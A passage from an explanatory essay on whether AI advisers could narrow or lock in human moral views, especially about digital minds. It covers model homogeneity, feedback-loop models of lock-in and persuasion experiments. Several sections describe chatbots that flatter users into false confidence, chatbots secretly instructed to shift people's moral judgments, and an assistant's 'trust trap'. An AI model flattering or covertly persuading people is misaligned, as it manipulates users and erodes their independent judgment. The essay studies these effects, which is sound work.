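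A single model can also hide disagreement among people. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Takemoto on the Moral Machine, a project that asked people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The larger models mostly agreed with the human majority, but they gave almost the same answer every time, even where people's preferences were a matter of degree. If 60% of people favour one choice, such a model may make that choice nearly every time, and officials who consulted it repeatedly would rarely see the choice that the other 40% favour.

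Survey answers are an imperfect guide to how a system will advise a government. Freeborn warns against calling them beliefs, since a model may be playing a role and may change its answers under pressure. But the answers show what users are likely to hear in an ordinary conversation, and on many disputed questions users would hear much the same thing from every system.

### Where the sameness comes from

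The models learn from much of the same text, which may overrepresent people who write a lot online. Freeborn found that the models' views tended to match those of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and of a related community that stresses probabilistic reasoning. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) found the same leaning by asking ten models where they would give money. The post on Newcomb's problem suggests that the models' answer may be more common among people who discuss decision theory online.

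Similar post-training may also push AI systems with different origins towards the same outlook. Post-training is the stage in which developers take a model trained to predict text and use examples and human ratings to turn it into an assistant. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared one version of Llama before and after this stage. Before it, the model's answers on whether the world is good, safe and alive fell within the normal human range. Afterwards, they were bleaker than that range and close to those of the other assistants. This evidence comes from only one model.

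Developers also train models on text written by other models. Jiang and colleagues list this and shared data as possible causes of the similarities they found, though they could not confirm either because companies keep their training details secret. Training on another model's text would pass its errors on directly. If millions of users post a popular system's answer that programs cannot suffer, its competitors' next models may learn the claim from those posts.

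Finally, models may agree because they are right. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that a smaller range of answers is not a problem in itself and can be a sign of greater accuracy. Bentham's Bulldog likewise treats agreement between systems that reason in very different ways as evidence that they are right. The principle is sound, but today's systems are too similar for their agreement to be strong evidence.

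### Buying from several developers

The officials can most easily get some variety by consulting systems from different companies, but they should not expect much. When Kim and colleagues compared 71 models, pairs agreed on wrong answers 27 percentage points more than chance on average, and having the same developer raised that agreement by only about two points. Most of the overlap therefore remains when the officials switch to a rival supplier.

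How people organise a consultation with several AI systems may matter as much as which systems they consult. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had groups of models generate ideas together. Replacing a single model with a mixture of DeepSeek, GPT and Claude increased the variety of ideas by 34% and 15% in two kinds of group where some members had more authority. In groups of equals, which already produced varied ideas, the mixture reduced variety by 4%.

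Discussion can also remove differences between AI systems. In a comment on *LLMs views on philosophy 2026*, a reader described pasting two models' answers to each other. GPT-5 defended moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, while Claude Opus 4.1 at first rejected it but eventually conceded. GPT-5 may have had the better argument, or Claude may just have been more agreeable. The officials could better judge which if they recorded each system's answer and reasons before letting the systems confer.

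### Different rules for reasoning

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, has proposed creating variety deliberately. In the version that Bentham's Bulldog describes, developers would train several superintelligent systems to follow different epistemic constitutions (sets of rules for forming beliefs). One constitution might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general theories. They could also differ on how closely a theory has to fit the data, or on how to apply lessons from science to questions outside science.

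The developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. They would put the philosophical questions to the systems that did best. They could also combine the answers of several of these systems, so that the future did not depend on the quirks of one constitution.

The plan's weak point is trusting a system on philosophical questions because it does well on checkable ones. Suppose two systems forecast equally well. One starts from the intuition that nothing made of silicon can feel, while the other accepts the simplest theory it can find, on which experience depends only on how a system processes information. Both predict exactly how a program will respond to a threat to delete it, so no forecasting contest can show which is right about whether the program suffers. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that success in ethics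 may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but thinks this plan is about as close as people can get to knowing that an AI's answers are right.

Testing could also reduce the variety that Shulman wants to create. If the developers keep only the highest-scoring system, they are left with one adviser. Even if they keep the five best, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that accurate systems will tend to share errors. The developers could compensate by selecting systems that score well but mostly get different questions wrong. They can measure both on questions with checkable answers, though systems that make different errors there might still make the same errors in ethics.

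Another uncertainty is whether training can give a system a way of reasoning that it applies everywhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow also helped. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's test score without improving its results in separate audits.

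Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the same is true of epistemic constitutions, a system that learned to distrust intuition on standard puzzles might still default to the common view when officials ask about digital minds. Ten constitutions could then produce ten styles of argument that reach the same conclusions. Developers should therefore check for variety on questions outside the training.

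### One system that presents several views

Most people will probably consult only one chatbot, so any variety of views they meet will have to come from that chatbot. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) shows how a single answer might present several views. Its statistical model estimates the probability that an AI system is conscious separately under each of several theories. For language models from 2024, it started with a one-in-six probability of consciousness under every theory, then updated it on the evidence. The median result ranged from 2%, on theories that stress similarity to living things or physical fields, to 57%, on one that stresses complex thinking. The paper warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, because the starting probability was largely arbitrary. But officials who read it would learn that their answer depends mostly on which theory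 they accept, which a single verdict would have hidden.

Chatbots can already produce more variety than they usually show. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased it. In their sample, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors for time instead of one. All 750 answers together had variety equivalent to about six equally common metaphors, but without those 132 it fell to about two.

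Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that telling a model it was a philosopher changed few of its positions, whereas a 171-word prompt based on contemplative ideas changed more than half. Even with different prompts, though, all the views come from one system. If its training left out the best argument for a position, the model will also omit it when prompted to defend that position.

Developers' rules determine how much of this variety users get by default. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information where reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. It should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues such as abortion, and may decline to share a view while admitting that it has one. It should treat ethics as an open field of inquiry instead of adopting one theory. It may reach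 unconventional conclusions in discussion, but should strongly prefer conventional behaviour.

Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should similarly describe the significant views on a contested topic fairly, present each in its strongest form, and avoid unsolicited opinions. It should give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it.

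The documents differ more in how they try to shape a model. *How political blinders hinder thought* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI comparing the Model Spec with a leaked version of Anthropic's document. Barak said that the Spec mostly tells the assistant what to do, while Anthropic's text tries to convince Claude of the reasons, but he was unsure whether this makes much difference. It could matter for keeping views varied, because a system that understands why it should present several views has some guidance when no rule covers a question. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give some support to teaching reasons.

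Both companies' rules protect users from having one moral view pressed on them. In Wiblin's *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill worries that a handful of people inside AI companies are deciding the character of systems that will advise everyone else. He similarly favours systems that help users reflect and consider other people without promoting a particular moral theory.

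A rule that gives views space in proportion to their acceptance works poorly for questions that people want to keep open. In 1700, it would have given very little space to the view that slavery should be abolished. If few people today believe that programs can suffer, a chatbot that follows the rule will mention the possibility briefly, and its users will have little reason to take it more seriously.

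### What variety costs

A developer who wants varied systems has to accept that some will hold worse views than the best system it could build. Whether this is worthwhile depends again on how correlated the systems' errors are. Suppose the officials average the estimates of a good adviser and a worse one. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, the average beats the good adviser alone as long as the worse adviser's typical error is no more than about 63% larger. At a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 23%. A somewhat worse system with an unusual outlook can therefore be more useful than a slightly worse copy of the best one.

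Variety in AI systems' philosophical views protects people only when irreversible acts require the agreement of several systems, or of people who have heard from several. It is dangerous if each system can act alone. Suppose each of ten systems has a 5% chance of approving some irreversible mistake. If they all think alike, the chance that at least one approves it is 5%. If their errors are independent, it is about 40%. But if their errors are independent and at least six of the ten have to approve, the chance that the mistake is approved falls to about three in a million.

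People can also undo the benefit of variety by consulting only the AI system they like best. The companies that run digital minds would have a strong incentive to use a system that says programs cannot suffer, and could truthfully tell the officials that a respected AI supports them. The officials could guard against this by naming the systems they will consult before anyone knows their answers. They cannot do much about citizens who choose their own chatbots. *Narrowing the Horizon* notes that personalised systems can create echo chambers narrower than the range of views those systems present overall, and developers earn more by pleasing users than by challenging them.

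Finally, a chatbot can be so balanced that it hides a good argument. If philosophers found a serious flaw in the case for treating programs as property, a chatbot that always gave both sides equal space would make the question look as open as before. Anthropic's constitution warns against false balance, and the Model Spec's appeal to evidence also supports avoiding it, but applying either rule requires judging which arguments are good. A system that judges badly might dismiss the new argument as a fringe opinion or declare the question settled. Users could more easily check its judgment if it showed them the argument, the best reply and how much weight it gave each.

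## How people and AI models can confirm each other's errors

Values can become locked in even if no ruler or guardian AI enforces them. Suppose a chatbot says that programs cannot suffer, its users repeat this in posts, and the developer trains the next model on those posts. The new model gives the same answer more firmly because more people now seem to agree with it. Its users then become more certain because they see it as an outside expert, although nobody has learned anything new about whether programs can suffer.

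Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift. The loop works because users take the AI's view as independent confirmation of their own, though the AI learned from them, and developers train on users' opinions as if the AI had not influenced them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes this loop from model collapse, in which models lose information by training on other models' output. This loop runs through people, so removing machine-written text from the training data would not break it.

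### The threshold

Qiu and colleagues model a group of N agents who all estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every agent measures the number with some random error. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements so far, and its confidence in that belief grows in proportion to how many measurements it has made.

Each agent also has a combined belief, which mixes its private belief with what others report and gives more weight to whichever is more confident. Agents see one another's combined beliefs but not their private ones. A report may therefore contain evidence the listener supplied earlier, which the listener then counts again.

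A table of numbers called the trust matrix, W, sets how far each agent believes the others. An entry of 0 means that one agent ignores another, 0.1 means that it counts the other's stated confidence at a tenth, and 1 means that it accepts it in full. If p lists the agents' private confidence and q their combined confidence, then

q(next step) = p(next step) + W · q(now)

In the version with a chatbot, one agent is the AI and the other N − 1 are people, who do not talk to each other. The AI's trust in each person is λ1, which stands for how strongly training pulls it towards that person's opinions. Each person's trust in the AI is λ2. Everyone's belief reaches the truth if

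(N − 1) · λ1 · λ2 ≤ 1

If the product is greater than 1, the probability that they reach the truth is zero.

Suppose there are 100 users, with λ1 = 0.05 and λ2 = 0.15, so that the product of the three numbers is 0.75. One user makes a measurement and gains one unit of confidence. The user tells the AI, which gains 0.05 units. Each of the 100 users then gains 0.0075 units from the AI, or 0.75 units in total. The next round adds 0.56 units and the one after that 0.42, so the repeated gains shrink towards zero. New measurements keep their influence, and beliefs reach the truth.

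If λ2 rises to 0.25, the product is 1.25. The first echo is larger than the original measurement, and after 50 trips it is about 70,000 times as large. Real evidence accumulates far more slowly, so new measurements soon have almost no effect on what the users believe. The users settle on whatever the first few measurements suggested and grow more and more certain of it. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations with a product of 1.1, and the group settled on a false value every time, whereas it moved towards the truth when the product was 0.9.

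Even above the threshold, each person's private average approaches the truth, so a user who ignored the AI's reports and used only their own measurements would find the mistake. The theorem as printed refers to this private average, but its proof is about the combined belief.

### What the theorem leaves open

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak. It is met when the number of users, the model's trust in each user (λ1) and each user's trust in the model (λ2) multiply to more than 1. With 100 users, both trust values need to be only slightly above 0.1. With a million users and λ2 = 0.25, any λ1 above four in a million would be enough. But they also note that people give each voice less weight as a group grows, so a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If training averages users' opinions instead of adding up their confidence,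 λ1 is about one in a million and the product is only 0.25. The danger therefore depends on whether training treats a million similar opinions as a million pieces of evidence, which nobody has measured for a real chatbot.

The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the users will be. In the example with a product of 1.25, the equations imply a lasting error typically less than a tenth of the error in one measurement, because the early mistakes of 100 people mostly cancel out. That depends on the mistakes being independent, and no level of trust will remove a bias that everyone shares.

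In the model, lock-in lasts only while trust stays high. The result still holds if trust varies slowly, as long as the product stays above the threshold. But if λ2 falls back from 0.25 to 0.15 after the 50 trips, the echo shrinks by a quarter on each trip and returns to its original size after about 39 more. It is hard to get confident people to lower their trust. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that closely matches its user's views earns trust, the user relies on it more, and its influence then holds the user to the preferences it learned in the past. If the assistant also flatters the user, they may never notice that anything needs correcting.

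Qiu and colleagues name two forces that their model leaves out, which are fact-checking by people and knowledge that AI gets from somewhere other than its users. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, include checking and filtering in a similar model. Let a be the share of people's information that comes from AI, g the factor by which human networks magnify an error, v the share of errors that people catch or forget, and f the share of the AI's errors that a regulator filters out before they spread. Errors die away if

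(1 − v) · [(1 − a) · g + a · (1 − f)] < 1

Suppose half of people's information comes from AI, networks magnify errors by 30%, and people catch 10% of them. To keep the system stable, the regulator has to filter out about 8% of the AI's errors. If people catch 15%, it doesn't have to filter any. The formula also implies that whenever human networks magnify errors, getting more information from AI makes the system more stable, because people pass fewer errors to one another. Whether AI makes the loop worse therefore depends partly on how badly people mislead each other without it.

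### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had the small model GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions on a topic and an authority they consulted. The people were told that the authority was an expert, but it formed its opinions by reading theirs. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. They included whether a shrinking population is good for the young, and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis.

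Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held across eight runs. On the Ginsburg topic, they began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

One transcript shows the double counting. An agent believed that Ginsburg's decision not to retire was selfish, and the authority gave the same opinion in identical words. The agent took this as confirmation and adopted the stronger view that she had failed her ideals.

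The agents' agreement is easier to explain than their extreme views. In the mathematical model, people settle on a mixture of their early beliefs, so two evenly matched camps would end up somewhere in the middle. The instructions may have pushed the agents towards extremes by requiring them to state their view in fewer than ten words, take an unambiguous stance, and not call the issue complex. The same language model also played all 101 parts, so any leaning it had would have affected every one. The simulation shows that language models can act out the loop, but it is poor evidence about where real people would end up.

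### The WildChat evidence

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that gave people free access to ChatGPT's models if they agreed to share their transcripts. The version they used contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year.

They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in total, and arranged them in a tree that branches from broad subjects to specific ones. To gauge variety, they picked random pairs of concepts and measured the size of the smallest branch containing both. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. The main tests covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

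The hypothesis predicts that variety in users' messages will fall over time. On these value-laden concepts, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues considered whether people had moved different kinds of work to the two models, but thought this would not explain such a large difference on these concepts. They suggest that people may also discover more uses for a chatbot over time, which would increase variety.

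A second prediction is that the trend in variety will turn downwards when the site switches to a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data. It did so at all three switches the researchers could test, though at one of them other measures of variety gave no clear result. They then analysed the most active 1% of users, controlling for the individual user, language, date and other factors. All six estimates showed variety falling after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not one of them.

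Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are unsure why variety dropped. A new version of a chatbot can change what people use it for, even if it has learned nothing from them. The measure also records the subjects people raise, not their opinions on them. If one user asks for the best case against abortion and another asks for the best case in favour, their messages contain much the same concepts. Variety could therefore drop while opinions stayed as far apart as before.

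Later work gives more reasons for doubt. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months. Usage across the whole group changed about three times as much as individuals' habits did, mostly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. The trends in WildChat could have the same cause, although the estimates for individual users partly guard against this. They also found that WildChat contains far more expert users than an ordinary chatbot's audience. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) adds that WildChat users knew others would see their conversations, and that nearly 95% of users in a larger release of the data had only one conversation.

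Tests for a change at a particular date can also mislead. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew an earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. The similarity measure had been responding to comment length. With length held constant across about six million comments, the release date looked no different from more than 2,000 other dates. Testing arbitrary dates in WildChat would similarly show whether the three downward turns are unusual.

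The models in the study also date from 2023 and early 2024, several generations ago. The follow-up work described here adds theory and criticism but does not repeat the test on newer models. For now, the WildChat results are a reason to run a better study, ideally one in which an AI company randomly varies what its chatbot tells people.

### Questions that nobody can measure

In the mathematical model, people below the threshold reach the truth because new measurements keep correcting them, but the officials who want to know whether programs can suffer have nothing to measure. Suppose instead that each of the 100 users forms one opinion at the start, receives no evidence afterwards, and consults an AI with no opinion of its own. If the product is 0.75, each person's original opinion keeps about a quarter of the weight in their final view, and the other 99 opinions share the rest. If the product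 is 1.25, everyone reaches the same mixture of the original opinions. Neither group reaches the truth unless the original opinions average out to it.

For philosophical questions, the threshold separates lasting disagreement from consensus, whether or not the consensus is correct. Staying below it is still worthwhile because some people will keep views that the majority might later find to be right.

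Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a closely related case. Each person gets only one piece of information, at the start, and an AI repeatedly trains on people's beliefs and reports back to them. They compare the consensus people reach with the average of everyone's original information. When a majority and a minority each talk mostly among themselves, the majority's information counts for too much even without the AI. An AI that retrains quickly copies this imbalance and feeds it back. If the AI retrains slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data bring the consensus closer to that average than having no AI would, across the full range of societies they consider, but above a certain speed essentially no weighting does.

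This suggests that developers should be slow to update models on current opinion about open philosophical questions. Giving extra weight to minority views is less reliable, because in Acemoglu and colleagues' model it helps only when the two groups are moderately separated. They also find that several specialised AI systems, each trained on the views of people with first-hand knowledge of its topic, always improve learning compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. These findings are hard to apply to digital minds because people disagree about who, if anyone, has first-hand knowledge of what a program feels.

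New arguments and unexpected cases can correct people's philosophical views, much as new measurements would, but only if they don't all come from the AI. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how true examples can mislead. Suppose an official suspects that programs cannot suffer and asks a chatbot for relevant cases. An agreeable chatbot mentions a calculator and a thermostat but leaves out the harder cases. If the official takes these for a fair sample, they become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

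Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, found that a flattering chatbot can make even a perfectly rational simulated user dangerously confident in a false belief. This still happened when they prevented the chatbot from making false claims, or when they told the user that the chatbot might be flattering them. A label warning officials about flattery would therefore not be enough to prevent the problem.

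Fact-checking and filtering help less in philosophy, where errors are harder to recognise. Computer-checked proofs can give models mathematical knowledge that does not depend on users' opinions, but developers have no such source for moral questions.

Developers can test whether a model changes its mind for good reasons. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the principle that nobody should be able to predict which way a rational person's next change of mind will go. If a model regularly leans further towards its initial view after thinking it over, it is probably reinforcing that view instead of responding to evidence. The researchers found this pattern widely, in forecasts, value-laden debates and judgments of academic papers. In forecasting, where they could check the answers, models that showed more of it were less accurate. The test needs no answer key, so developers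 could use it on philosophical questions. But it cannot show that a model is right, and a model that never changed its mind would pass.

### Weakening the loop

The product falls if people trust the AI less, if training gives less weight to people's opinions, or if fewer people both consult the AI and supply its training data. In the example with 100 users and λ1 = 0.05, people would have to keep their trust at or below 0.2. But they would then also learn less from the AI when it was right, and would lose much of its benefit if it is better at philosophy than they are.

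Developers could instead lower λ1. Halving it from 0.05 to 0.025 reduces the product from 1.25 to 0.625 without requiring people to trust the AI less. But the AI would also learn more slowly from people who have good reasons to change their minds. If λ1 were zero, the loop would disappear, but the AI would keep repeating the moral views in its original data, and a society that relied on it could be stuck with those views.

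Training on opinions that the AI has not shaped avoids much of this trade-off. When trust varies between people, the product becomes a sum, and each person adds the AI's trust in them times their trust in the AI. Someone who forms an opinion without consulting the AI adds nothing to the sum, but the AI can still learn from them. In the example, if 20 of the 100 users did this, the sum would fall from 1.25 to 1, which is just low enough.

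The result also depends on whose opinions the developers leave out. Suppose half the users trust the AI at 0.45 and the other half at 0.05, so the average is still 0.25. The sum falls only to 1.125 if the developers ignore the less trusting half, but to 0.125 if they ignore the more trusting half. Developers who train mostly on their keenest users' conversations are therefore choosing the data most likely to sustain the loop.

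Splitting users among several AI systems has a similar effect. Ten systems that each learned from and advised ten people would have a product of 0.125 each, but the benefit would not last if they all trained on the same public text. A personal assistant with a single user needs much more trust to cross the threshold, because at least one of the two has to give more weight to the other than to itself. A flattering assistant that gives its user's opinions twice the weight of its own evidence would cross the threshold once the user's trust in it passed 0.5.

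A more direct remedy is to teach models not to count the same evidence twice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on artificial problems that stated which reports contained a new observation and which only passed on an old one. With ordinary training, eight repeats of old evidence typically shifted a model's answer by an amount equivalent to moving from 50% to about 75%. With the new training, the shift was equivalent to moving from 50% to about 53%. The models also responded more accurately to new evidence, so they had not simply learned to ignore what people told them.

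Real posts rarely come with such labels. Someone who writes that programs cannot suffer may not remember whether they first got the idea from a chatbot. The digital-minds government could create labelled data by asking a sample of citizens to write down their opinions and reasons before they consult any AI on the question, and again afterwards. Developers could train on the first set, and comparing the two sets would show how much the AI had changed people's minds. This would work less well each year, since citizens who had never discussed the question with an AI might still have picked up its answer from friends who had.

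## What AI use does to the range of human moral views

If the digital-minds government surveyed citizens before and after they consulted AI, it would have to check separately whether AI changed their views, whether it drew those views towards the same position, and whether the changes lasted. A question closes only if all three happen. A chatbot that persuades half its users that programs suffer and the other half that they don't changes many minds without making them more alike. One that moves everybody a point towards "yes" on a ten-point scale leaves them disagreeing as much as before. If people return to their original views within a week, the question also stays open.

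Suppose each conversation moves a user 10% of the way from their current view to the chatbot's. If the changes last, ten conversations shrink the spread of opinion to about 35% of its original size. If each change fades before the next conversation, the spread never falls below 90%. If half the users consult a chatbot with a different view, opinion becomes more uniform within each half, but the two halves gather around different views.

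### Persuasion and how long it lasts

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a short conversation can have a lasting effect on people's moral judgments. They had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the same behaviour again. In half the rounds, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the rating. In the others, it chatted about neutral topics, such as cats and dogs.

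When the chatbot pushed for a stricter judgment, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. When it pushed for a more lenient one, the average fell from about 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, the 47 people who answered again had kept these changes. Their averages had moved a little further, to 4.7 and 6.8, but not by a statistically significant amount. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats. The persuasion had a much less consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the behaviour.

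The experiment shows that a chatbot can change moral judgments for at least two weeks, but it can't show that AI makes people's views more alike. The researchers designed the chatbot to persuade people to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, so any success would move people towards the middle. The sample was small, and the results for stricter judgments come from only 26 people. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, although Teng and colleagues report that this does not explain their results. Because the comparison was with small talk, some of the change might come from spending five minutes thinking about the case.

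Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the persuasion, but the similar ratings are weak evidence for this, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever makes it.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested two chatbots, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. Their 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in the weight they gave to rules and by 0.98 in the weight they gave to consequences. By the final test, these gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Much of the effect therefore lasted, though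 the paper's description of the decay as slight seems to understate it.

People in each group gave more weight to their chatbot's principle without giving less to the other. If a population used only the chatbot that argued from consequences, it would therefore drift towards consequentialism, while a population that used both would split.

Moral advice from a machine seems to influence people about as much as advice from a person. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, advice to minimise deaths moved the median judgment from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, and robots and human advisers had similar effects.

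Other experiments mostly had similar results. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did, although some decisions were harder to influence, especially those based on negative emotions. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had people judge moral dilemmas after hearing answers that most people would reject, given either by actors on a video call or by recordings presented as an AI. The supposed AI swayed people less than the actors did when it gave only answers, but almost as much when it added a sentence or two of reasoning.

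### What ordinary assistants do

Most people use chatbots that have not been instructed to promote a school of ethics. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included sharing money with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when that argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. This effect did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions.

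Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the chatbot's effect, and 82% expected it to push people further apart. It instead brought them closer together, probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions things people have not thought of. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to flatter more, the narrowing disappeared, but people did not move significantly further apart than those who had no chatbot.

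The spread of political opinions, by contrast, did not narrow in a larger experiment. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six popular models, mostly about policy proposals. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views, and the six models had very similar effects. But the spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not significantly different from the change in a control group that talked about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans did not narrow either.

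The difference may arise because few people have a settled view on how to play an unfamiliar economic game, whereas many know where they stand on taxes. If so, AI might narrow opinion on digital minds more easily than opinion on taxes, because most people have hardly thought about digital minds.

These two experiments measured only immediate effects, and the studies that found lasting changes instructed their chatbots what to argue. None of this research shows that an ordinary chatbot makes people's moral views permanently more alike.

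AI writing assistants can shift people's opinions without a conversation. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people, whose views moved towards the AI's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Teng and colleagues point out that the shift occurred even when people had been warned of the bias beforehand.

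An AI assistant makes its users' moral views more alike only if its advice is consistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that an early version of ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the question was worded, and that it could sway people in either direction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* later found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas had become more utilitarian from one version to the next. Consistent advice is more useful to each user, but it also pushes everyone in the same direction, and rival models often give similar answers.

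AI can also widen a discussion. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) placed 221 people in online threads about everyday topics and included an AI in some of the threads. The average similarity between people's posts was 0.30 when the AI took part and 0.40 when it didn't. Without the AI, people wrote mostly about a few common themes, such as football. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot could add to the arguments in a discussion even when people knew it was AI. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that liberal and conservative commenters on one platform moved further apart after ChatGPT's release but became less hostile. All three studies measured what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

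### Uniform style and uniform belief

There is better evidence that AI makes people write alike than that it makes them think alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) analysed over 880,000 texts. After ChatGPT's release, writing complexity began to vary less among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. Such before-and-after comparisons can mislead, as Liu's withdrawn finding about Reddit shows, but the researchers also ran a controlled test in which three language models polished 2,000 texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The variance in complexity typically fell by 21 to 50%, though one combination of model and instruction seemed to raise it. The polishing hardly changed the content. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in meaning,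 87% of the scores comparing original and polished texts were above 0.95.

This test could not have changed anyone's beliefs, because the models edited old texts without the writers' involvement. People with opposite views on abortion can write equally smooth prose, though a uniform style can make their differences harder to see. Sourati and colleagues also trained programs to guess people's moral values from their writing, using questionnaires the writers had filled in. On a standard accuracy score, random guessing scored 0.521. The programs scored 0.640 on the original texts and 0.578 on the polished ones, so polishing removed about half of their advantage over chance.

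Human readers can also misjudge people who write with AI. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write about political issues with and without AI, and asked 11,091 others to judge the results. Writers seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures when they used AI, but their political opinions seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Officials who read citizens' AI-assisted letters about digital minds might therefore think people hold stronger views than they do.

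Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that the narrowing extends beyond style. Language models favour likely continuations, so unusual perspectives and ways of reasoning tend to drop out of their text, and people who rely on that text may gradually lose them too. They also warn that models' tendency to reason in explicit steps could discourage intuitive thinking. That would matter in ethics, where an intuition about a single case can be the best reason to doubt a theory.

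This opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, reviews earlier studies and includes no new experiment. Its evidence about opinions includes studies of deliberately biased models, which are better evidence of what AI can do to people's views than of what ordinary use has done. *AI chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write, and think*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the paper also acknowledges that some standardisation is useful, because it makes communication easier and can reduce prejudice against nonstandard dialects.

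### Questions instead of verdicts

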